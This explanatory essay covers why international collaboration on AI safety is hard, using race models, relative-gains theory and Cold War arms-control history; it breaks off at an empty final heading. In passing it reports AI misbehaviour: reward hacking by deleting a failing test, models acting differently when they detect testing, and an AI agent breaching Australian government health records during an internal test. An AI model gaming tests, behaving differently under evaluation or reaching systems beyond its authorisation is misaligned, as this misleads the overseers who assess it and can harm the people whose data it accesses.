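# Why International Collaboration on AI Safety Is Hard, and What Might Make It Easier

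## What collaboration on AI safety means

International collaboration on AI safety is work that people or institutions in different countries do together to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Governments have called for it since November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and did so again at later summits. Researchers, companies and non-profit groups also call for it. So far, these groups have agreed on aims far more often than they have run research projects or tests together. This is usually attributed to divides between countries, academic disciplines and cultures.

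### Basic terms

AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. A standard example of a problem it addresses is reward hacking, in which developers train a system by scoring its behaviour and the system gets a high score in a way they did not intend. For instance, a system meant to repair faulty software might delete the test that reveals the fault, which raises its score but leaves the software broken.

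AI ethics is the research field concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and the present harms of AI. A typical problem is a hiring tool that learns from a firm's past decisions and marks down the kinds of applicants the firm used to reject.

Either field could study the hiring tool but would diagnose its problems differently. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, whereas ethics researchers trace it to institutions and data that carry old inequalities into the new system. A safety researcher would therefore work on the tool's training and testing, while an ethics researcher would ask whose interests it serves and might call for regulation or for giving applicants a say in its design.

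A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, defines frontier models by capability alone, with no threshold for model size or the computing power used in training.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves. For instance, evaluators might test whether a model gives a novice real help towards making a biological weapon. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule this out (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The report, produced by more than 100 experts, also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably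 predict how a model behaves in use. This is partly because models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment.

A safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and others followed. Both governments have since dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. The British body is now the AI Security Institute. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and, in October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Safety institute" is still the convenient label for all of them.

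### Coordination, collaboration and cooperation

How much countries already work together on AI safety depends on what counts as working together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes three terms that most people use interchangeably. Cooperation is the broadest and includes both coordination and collaboration. Coordination means acknowledging shared views, or agreeing to pursue common goals independently and in parallel, while collaboration means pursuing a shared goal jointly.

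Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to guide the development and use of AI so as to gain its benefits. Signing it did not commit them to any joint work. Their example of collaboration is the American and British safety institutes' joint testing of OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

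A government can sign a statement on AI safety without showing anyone its data, methods or weak points, but collaborating on a joint test may require it to reveal all three. The risks of working with a rival come from that exposure.

Not everyone distinguishes collaboration from coordination this way. Bucknall and colleagues note that scholars of international relations and of management define the terms differently. The World Internet Conference lists joint "red teaming" (deliberate attempts by several parties to find a model's weaknesses) under coordinated governance, although it is collaboration by the definitions above. Some activities involve both. Experts from many countries collaborated to write the *International AI Safety Report*, while most governments only coordinated, by each nominating an adviser.

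There is some evidence that the more demanding kind of work is rarer. The World Internet Conference assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks as of August 2026. More than half had relatively stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms, aligning standards and sharing evaluation protocols. Fewer than 30% had them for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. The assessors relied on public information, so they would have missed confidential government channels, and the 24 countries are not a representative sample. The categories do not match coordination and collaboration exactly, but the gap is consistent with coordination being easier.

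### Why anyone wants joint work

The most common argument for collaboration is that harm crosses borders. A company may build a system in one country, sell it in a second and cause damage in a third. In 2026, for example, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) gained access to Australian government health care records during an internal test at the American company OpenAI, according to *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* (Hall, 2026). *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (TechSpot, 2026) dates the breach to 18 June and reports a three-month delay before disclosure.

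The company did not know of the breach for months, according to *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026), so a duty to notify other governments would not have solved the problem by itself. The case supports joint work on detection at least as much as joint rules on disclosure, because somebody has to notice an incident before anyone can report it.

Another argument for collaboration is that no country has all the expertise. Language is the clearest example. Users can sometimes get around a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was uncommon in its training data, and a team of English speakers will struggle to find these weaknesses or judge the answers. Bucknall and colleagues single out multilingual testing as an area where global cooperation could be especially useful, because it needs knowledge of many languages and cultures. Pooling effort also makes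 sense because some research costs more than any single party can pay.

Competition can also discourage caution. Suppose two companies would both prefer to test their new models for another three months. If only one waits, it risks losing customers to the other, so each has a reason to release early. Bengio and colleagues describe this pressure among companies and also among states, which may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own industry, particularly if they believe other countries are not doing the same. An agreement can help if each side can tell whether the other is keeping it. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence yet on how well these work over the long term.

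The case for joint work on AI safety supports only particular kinds of it, because international coordination also has drawbacks. It limits national sovereignty, leaves countries less room to try out different rules, and can take years when governments have different priorities. For these reasons, Bengio and colleagues treat where coordination is needed and what form it should take as open questions.

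### Who holds what

Joint work is attractive partly because the things it needs lie in different hands. The table sets out the main groups in simplified form.

| Actor | What it holds | What it tends to lack |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Models, training data, internal test results, records of incidents | Independence, since they judge products they sell |
| Universities | Independence, research methods, knowledge of local languages and societies | Computing power and access to unreleased models |
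| Safety institutes | A public mandate, specialist testers, sometimes early access to models | Power to compel a company to take part |
| Governments | Legal authority, public money, control over sensitive information | Technical staff, and authority outside their borders |
| International bodies | Contacts across many countries, common terms and standards | Models of their own and strong means of enforcement |
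| Non-profit groups | Outside scrutiny, freedom to bring together people from rival countries | Legal authority and guaranteed access |

The most lopsided of these relationships is between companies and everybody else. Developers know what data they used, what went wrong during development and how a model did in internal tests, but they disclose only part of this. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets or the security of the model. Developers also use internal systems more capable than anything they have released.

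Outsiders can rarely make up the difference by building a comparable model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading one at hundreds of millions of dollars and report that such costs have grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Most of the builders are in the United States and China, which produced 64.5% and 24.2% of the notable AI models from 2024 counted in the same volume. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier". Even so, a linguist in Nairobi who knows how a model fails in Swahili will usually depend on a foreign company for access to it.

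Safety institutes also differ in their legal authority. The European Union's AI Office, which belongs to the international group of safety institutes, can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models on the European market and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Many other institutes have to rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

International bodies are multiplying. In July 2026, AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported the founding of the China-backed World AI Cooperation Organisation, whose first members include Russia, Brazil and ten African states. A new organisation like this can widen contact among its members, but it may not make contact with non-members any easier.

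### Three divides

Three explanations are often given for why there is so little joint work when so many parties have something to gain from it. Each claims that a gap exists and that this gap holds joint work back. The second claim is much harder to establish, because money, commercial secrecy and lack of time could produce the same result.

Collaboration on AI safety can mean collaboration between countries. In this sense, it is hard because political rivalry and national security rules keep researchers and institutions apart. The usual example is the rivalry between the two largest AI powers, the US and China, as in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). But allies can also be kept apart. In June 2026 the US government issued a directive to block foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic.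 The European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) treats the directive as a reckoning for Europe's dependence on American providers, though the Forum is an advocacy group demanding a summit on the subject. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes a "brief suspension". Even a brief suspension would have interrupted any European team that was testing those models with American colleagues, however well the two sides got on.

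**Between disciplines.** One claim is that people who work on AI risks have split into groups that seldom write together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same group. The figure leaves out work that appeared only in journals, preprints or company reports. It also doesn't establish whether the groups avoid each other, as a long-running dispute over priorities might suggest, or just work on different problems.

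Collaboration between cultures can mean between institutions or between nations. A company has reason to guard its methods while a university researcher builds a career by publishing, so a joint project can stall over what either may reveal. Nations may mean different things by "safety". Bengio and colleagues define a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction, and they narrowed their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier, dropping topics such as bias and privacy. In a foreword to that edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw ties safety in India and the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness, and calls for fair access to computing power and data. This difference in emphasis may not be cultural, since a country that depends on foreign models has an economic reason to ask for access whatever its values.

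Each kind of evidence on these claims has its own weakness. Theory can explain why rivals would hold back, but not whether they did. The historical cases are real, but they are few and involve other technologies. Publication records cover thousands of papers but miss the work that companies and governments keep private. Surveys capture only what people say, and only from those who chose to answer. Joint tests prove that particular partners can manage a particular task, but those partners are usually willing to cooperate. Joint statements are easy to sign. Case reports come closest to showing causes, but the publicized cases tend to be dramatic, and hardly anyone counts the visits and projects that went ahead without trouble.

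## Theory: why rivals hold back

Two states can both want safer AI and still refuse to do safety research together. A serious accident could harm both, so each gains if the other's systems are less likely to fail. But each must also consider what else the other would gain from the project, and no authority above them can punish a partner that cheats. Scholars of international relations call this lack of a common government "anarchy". Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argue in *Global AI governance* that anarchy is a particular problem for AI because states see the technology as a source of economic and military advantage. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said that American export controls undermined the prospects for cooperation on governing it.

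### Racing and cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of how competition can make AI less safe. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

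A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here, e is the team's enmity towards the rival. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, the most capable team usually wins the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety, but skimping can easily win the race when μ is small.

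Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. (A team may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is.) If all n teams choose the same safety level s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team then cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds risk, which lowers its expected payoff by about ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). This is the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. If the formula gives more than 1, the equilibrium is full safety.

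Two bitter enemies (n = 2, e = 1) with μ = 1 therefore settle at s = 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three formulas to some simple cases.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
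| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, lower enmity always reduces the risk of disaster, while extra teams usually raise it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result from a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry's resources among more competitors shifts them towards speed. Extra teams can reduce the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field.

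Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals', because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to cut corners. Knowing every team's capability can make the race safer or more dangerous than knowing only one's own, as the last two rows of the table show.

The model does not include joint research, but it suggests why a leader might avoid it. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e. With e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.6 chooses s = 0.6. If a joint project teaches the rival enough to shrink that lead to 0.4, the leader's safety level also falls to 0.4. But the same project could also make the race safer in other ways. Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing discoveries and merging projects to reduce enmity, and a merger also reduces the number of teams. The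 model also holds fixed how much safety precautions slow a team down, which most safety research aims to reduce.

### When rivals can restrain themselves

In the original model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states, so a small lead makes winning more likely but not certain. They call a race more decisive when a small lead improves the chance of winning by more. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is then more likely to help a state win.

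The case for keeping rivals ignorant of each other's capabilities also weakens when the model includes luck. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. They think races tend to become more decisive as the technology matures and success looks more certain. If so, openness would help most in the early stages, but nobody has measured how decisive the race for advanced AI is.

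Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a case where the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, as they would if both sides tested dangerous systems during the race. Both sides then invest less in safety, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival, and so is tempted to leave the work to the other. The same temptation could weaken a joint safety programme even between states with no secrets to protect.

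In both of these models, each side chooses its safety level once. In practice, a state can watch its rival and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and suggest that the results might also apply to the US and China. In their model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the leading company's capabilities get ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

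If that risk is low, the only equilibrium of the main kind studied is for both to race. If it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either can happen. Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain, which is a reason for joint safety research even among competitors. But it isn't enough by itself. In one version of the model, racing is still possible at some levels of risk even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

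Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, because a company that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This fits the advice in *The Closing Window* (2026) that the US and China should tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems are. The disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the teams in their model can use information about a rival only to race better, while states that can make agreements can also use it to check that the other side is holding back.

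*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes a different assumption. In the original model, when enmity is at its maximum, a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory. The new model allows a disaster to be much worse. In it, two states choose between pausing work on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant domain) and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe.

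The model has four possible situations. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If both are more afraid of losing, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. Sometimes the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Sometimes both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but neither wants to pause alone. The obstacle in this last situation is trust, so being able to check on each other would help a great deal. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely, but their model also includes conditions under which a pause would fail.

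There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how long the race would last. The data did not support the planned comparison between levels of risk, or show that players' own attitudes to risk mattered. The experiment and an accompanying model suggested instead that early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind influenced players' choices. This is only weak evidence about governments, which have more time, more advice and more at stake than players in a game.

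None of this shows that a race led any particular government to turn down joint research. The models represent enmity, decisiveness and the feared harm from a disaster as single numbers, but nobody has measured these for the US and China. Different values produce a race or a pause, so observing either one does little to confirm the theory. The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker, although its companies, universities and security agencies want different things. American and Chinese researchers, for example, often write papers together for reasons unrelated to their governments' rivalry. Causation may also run in the other direction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing makes cooperation on safety research much harder and encourages secrecy.

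### Relative gains

A state may refuse a project it expects to benefit from because it expects a rival to benefit more. The political scientist Joseph Grieco made this relative-gains argument in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). In his account, states care above all about stopping others from growing stronger relative to them, because their security depends on relative strength and today's partner might use its gains against them later.

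A made-up example shows how this could block safety research. Suppose a joint project gives a state and its rival a safety gain of S = 10 each. It also gives the rival a capability gain of T = 4, perhaps because the rival learns a training technique the state already knew. Let r be how much the state minds each unit of the rival's capability gain. The state joins if S − rT is positive.

At r = 1.5 the result is 10 − 6 = 4, so the state joins. At r = 3 it is 10 − 12 = −2, so the state refuses and both sides miss out on a safety gain of 10. The turning point is r = 2.5. Because a project needs both parties, one state with a high r can block it.

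Grieco's own, slightly different formula takes a state's payoff and subtracts the gap between the partner's payoff and its own, multiplied by the state's sensitivity to such gaps. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, points out that this formula can weaken Grieco's conclusion. If a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and the sensitivity is 0.7, the result is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state joins even though its partner gains more than twice as much.

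Lieshout's other objection, that Grieco leaves out what happens if the state refuses, matters more for AI. In Lieshout's example, a state facing destruction by a common enemy will accept an alliance even if its ally profits more. In the invented example, a state with r = 3 refuses because joining is worth −2 to it, which is worse than nothing. But if working alone left it with an expected loss of 5 from accidents, joining would be the better choice. Views about how dangerous AI is therefore affect not only how much states want cooperation but also whether relative gains prevent it.

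Some writers on AI also leave out the fear of accidents. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability times a "rivalry coefficient". By this definition, any state that slows down for safety while its rival continues becomes less secure. That fits a government that thinks only about its position, but not one that also fears accidents.

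The best-known reply to the relative-gains argument is Snidal's (1991) *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, which agrees that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but shows that it matters much less when there are more. The intuition is that a state that stays out of a project to deny one rival an advantage may fall behind all the others that join. Snidal also finds that relative gains matter much less if the states weren't already in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by cheating whatever the other does.

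Grieco and Snidal continued the dispute, joined by Robert Powell, in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal answered with a further proof that his central result did not depend on those assumptions.

In AI, the number of states involved depends on the work. American and Chinese developers produce most of the leading models, so work at the frontier is close to Snidal's two-state case, and Grieco's argument has some force there. Many more countries can help test models in different languages or agree on what counts as an AI incident, so the fear of helping one rival should matter less in that work.

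A leader could also compensate a lagging rival for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which the rival gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Sometimes both sides keep such a pact without outside enforcement because doing so serves their interests. When the rewards of leading are high, whether the pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

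### Which research is safest to share

A state cannot easily change how much it minds a rival's gains, but it can choose projects that give the rival little. Bucknall and colleagues look for such projects by examining four risks of working with a rival on technical AI safety.

The most distinctive risk is that safety research may advance the capabilities of AI systems everywhere, a by-product known as a capability externality. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers people prefer. This helps make the model safer, but it also makes it more useful. A state that wanted to be the only one to benefit from such a gain would have a reason not to share the research behind it.

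Joint work could also advance the rival in particular, either through its results or through the knowledge and equipment the partners share during the work. This is the T in the example above. Unlike a gain that helps both sides equally, one that mainly helps the laggard narrows the leader's advantage.

The other two risks concern secrets and sabotage. Researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate how AI could be used to attack it, and no government wants to give a rival that knowledge. A partner acting in bad faith could also put a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in a jointly built system, or misuse the resources it receives.

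Bucknall and colleagues then apply the four risks to four areas of research. They rate each one as follows.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes secrets | Opens a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
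| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

A verification mechanism is a technical way to check another party's claim about its AI systems or computing hardware, such as a developer's claim that it used no more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model. Checking a claim like this does not improve the model, and the parties can agree in advance which claims to check. Confirming that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset counts as verification, but an open-ended investigation into what data it used does not.

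There are exceptions. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification, might reveal properties of the system that its developers did not know about. Work on checks built into chips could require sensitive knowledge of hardware, and an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also see its security systems. A partner could also build a backdoor into the tools that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make such a backdoor harder to hide.

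Protocols are agreed procedures and good practices, such as companies' safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident, and standards for protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) from theft. They rank as the safest area for cooperation because they mostly record what all the parties already know, and nobody needs access to anyone else's models. The main dangers are political. States and companies have sometimes used standards bodies to pursue their own advantage, and political pressure could make the protocols less scientific.

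Infrastructure means the equipment and software that researchers use, from testing programs to a shared computing centre. It is harder to share safely because it has many uses. A computer cluster that runs safety experiments can also train a dangerous model, and connecting it to existing national systems may reveal how those systems work. Sharing does give each partner a better chance of noticing if another misuses the system. The risks vary widely, and general testing software, such as Britain's *Inspect* or Singapore's *Project Moonshot*, reveals little that is secret.

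Evaluations measure what a system can do, but they can also help developers make it more capable. To find out whether a model could do something dangerous, testers have to draw out its best performance, and the techniques for doing this can also improve it. Researchers found that telling a language model to think step by step produced much better results on many tasks, and some developers later put the instruction into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability can also show someone who is trying to build it whether they are making progress. Tests involving biological weapons or cyberattacks draw on specialist knowledge that governments guard closely. Tests for false or biased content don't have these problems, and neither does most research on what makes an evaluation reliable.

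### The case for joint research on verification

Verification research could also make other agreements possible. If two states want to limit a dangerous kind of AI but neither trusts the other, each needs a way to check that the other is complying. A state is unlikely to accept a tool that only its rival understands. Bucknall and colleagues argue that developing tools jointly would make both sides more willing to trust them and help ensure that they work with each side's equipment.

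*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause the development of frontier AI. The agreement can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Both countries continue to acquire computing power during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up. This leaves the other country less time to respond, so more monitoring is needed.

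In Gan's main example, where one country starts six months behind, the agreement can last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from holding even at the start. If both countries also commit to matching safety research that the other can verify, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. Each country could do this research separately. The figures come from an invented scenario and are not forecasts, but they illustrate how much could depend on better verification.

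Proving compliance can create security risks as well as financial costs. Gan cites work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because a state that reveals enough to prove it is complying may also reveal enough to endanger itself. Gan's model leaves out this risk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recognises a similar tension in choosing who should do the checking, for example a technical body with staff from the participating countries. The choice affects how much risk each government runs, but without some outside check, each would have to trust its rival's word.

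Joint research could help here too, by finding checks that reveal less. The Open Skies Treaty is a partial precedent. It lets members fly over each other's territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution, so the observed country knows in advance how much the others will see. An equivalent for AI might confirm how much computing power a training run used without revealing the model. Such methods are still at an early stage. Researching them is less risky than using them, because researchers can build and attack a prototype without letting anyone into a working data centre. The research's low risk rating therefore doesn't mean that inspections would be equally easy to accept.

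### How far to trust the ratings

The biggest limitation is that Bucknall and colleagues assess the risks of cooperation in each area but not the benefits. In the invented example, this means estimating T without S. A protocol that repeats what everyone already does might give the rival nothing (T = 0) and improve safety only slightly (S = 1), so it would be worth 1. A joint evaluation with S = 10 and T = 2 would be riskier but still the better project, worth 4 even to a state with r = 3.

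The ratings are also judgements, supported by reasons but not by data on how often joint projects leaked secrets or helped a rival, and other experts might rate the same areas differently. The differences between areas are small as well. No area scores worse than "moderate" on any risk, and evaluations score half a step worse than verification on three of the risks and the same on the fourth. The risks probably vary more within areas than between them. For example, a joint test for biased answers is surely easier for rivals to accept than joint work on the inner security of an AI chip, although evaluations have the worse overall rating.

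The ratings also don't match what governments have done so far. The American and British safety institutes tested a model together, and the International Network began its joint work with a pilot testing exercise, so both projects were evaluations. The ratings may still be right, because they concern geopolitical rivals and these institutes mostly belong to friendly governments. Allies mind each other's gains less, so they can accept a larger T for a useful result. But a low-risk rating is a poor guide to which projects will happen first, and Bucknall and colleagues warn against treating their ratings as a reason to avoid joint evaluations or infrastructure.

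## History: cooperation between Cold War rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union had every reason to hold back that the theory describes, yet during the Cold War they sometimes cooperated on nuclear weapons, the most sensitive technology either had. Advocates of working with rivals on AI safety often cite these cases. The cases differ considerably in who took part, how much each side had to reveal, and how clear it is that the cooperation achieved anything.

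### The Pugwash conferences

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, produced a much larger explosion than its designers expected. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone, made the crew ill and killed one of them. The next year, the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, also signed by Albert Einstein and nine others, urging scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the US, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, which gave its name to the conferences that followed.

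*The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) explains that scientists attended Pugwash as individuals and did not represent their governments. This made it an early track-II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts from different countries. But Pugwash still had ties to governments. In the 1960s the host country's national science academy paid for each conference, and in countries such as China and Czechoslovakia, scientific institutions acted as intermediaries between the scientists and the state.

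Staying neutral cost Pugwash funding. Its first patron, the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, was friendly with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, so anticommunists attacked the group. Pugwash dropped Eaton and then struggled to replace his money. According to *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, the American branch thought it needed $50,000 in 1963, but in most years it managed on about half that.

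The best-studied claim about Pugwash's influence concerns the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. At Pugwash and in a smaller US-Soviet study group, American scientists argued to Soviet colleagues that if one country built such defences, its rival might fear it could no longer deter an attack and respond by building more missiles to get through them. In *Communicators in the Cold War*, Kubbig (1996) credits these meetings with radically changing the Soviet leadership's position.

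Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, is more cautious. She finds only weak evidence that the Soviet scientists changed their government's view, and thinks it about equally likely that Soviet leaders would have agreed to limits anyway for other reasons. She still guesses that Pugwash contributed significantly to the treaty. But she thinks missile defence turned out to be something of a side issue in slowing the arms race, and that Pugwash had little or no influence on the agreement on offensive weapons reached the same year.

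Some people closely involved in negotiating the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground credited Pugwash directly. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash conferences, that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. This testimony is some evidence of Pugwash's influence, but Gorbachev had reason to be generous when speaking to a peace campaigner. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book about Pugwash, call its impact on world politics "modest".

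Historians may never settle the matter because, as Kraft and colleagues note, many relevant records are still classified and several existing accounts come from people in or close to the movement. Some critics have argued that Western scientists who campaigned for arms control were unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Even if Soviet officials did use the meetings to spread their own message, Western scientists could also have influenced the Soviet side.

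### Experts who change what governments believe

Political scientists call groups like the one Kubbig describes epistemic communities. Haas, in his *Introduction* (1992) to a set of studies on the subject, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a practical aim.

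Such a group gains influence when governments are uncertain. A leader who doesn't understand a technical problem may not know what the country's interests are, and so asks experts to explain how the problem works. The leader then uses their explanation to decide what policy to pursue. If experts in two countries give the same explanation, their governments may arrive at compatible policies without either becoming stronger or weaker. The group's influence can also outlast its advice if members take posts in ministries or international organisations.

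In the relative-gains argument, a state's view of the danger affects whether it joins a project. The state's own scientists can change that view.

Nuclear arms control is a standard example of cooperation between Cold War rivals. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that an American epistemic community, or network of experts, played a key role in creating the idea, which then spread to other countries. Because nobody had fought a nuclear war, leaders depended on experts' theories and models to judge how one might start and whether they could control it. Leaders who have never seen advanced AI cause a catastrophe are in a similar position.

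Adler also finds that the arms control community was several factions with some common ground. That is mildly encouraging for AI, where safety and ethics researchers are divided too. But factions with different beliefs about causes may give governments conflicting advice, and each government can then pick the experts it likes.

The evidence for the theory includes studies of several subjects, such as the ozone layer, whaling and banking. Haas's contributors compared countries where expert groups were active with countries where they were not, but these comparisons can't fully separate the experts' influence from the political conditions that led governments to listen to them. One study, on economic planning after the Second World War, indicated that experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict. Haas accepts that international power strongly affects how far states follow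 expert advice. Advanced AI is now close to the centre of American and Chinese politics, which makes it a hard case for the theory.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the US shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Allison (2024) explains why this made sense in *National Insecurity of AI*. Each superpower would have preferred its rival to have no nuclear weapons, but once both had them, each wanted the other government to keep tight control over any decision to launch.

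In terms of the earlier example, the safety gain S was large and the rival's capability gain T was close to zero. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, and Bucknall and colleagues note that the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The US also didn't have to allow any inspections. But the US gave the designs away rather than developing them with the Soviet Union, so this provides little evidence about whether rivals can work together. Bucknall and colleagues do not report what the Soviet Union did with the designs, so the case is better evidence that a leading state will share a safety device than that sharing one prevents accidents.

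An AI equivalent of the locks on nuclear weapons might be a technique that reliably reduces the risk of a system copying and improving itself without human approval. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could share such a technique if doing so revealed no commercial or military secrets. Methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback would be much harder to share with a rival, because they also make a model more useful.

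### Measuring each other's tests

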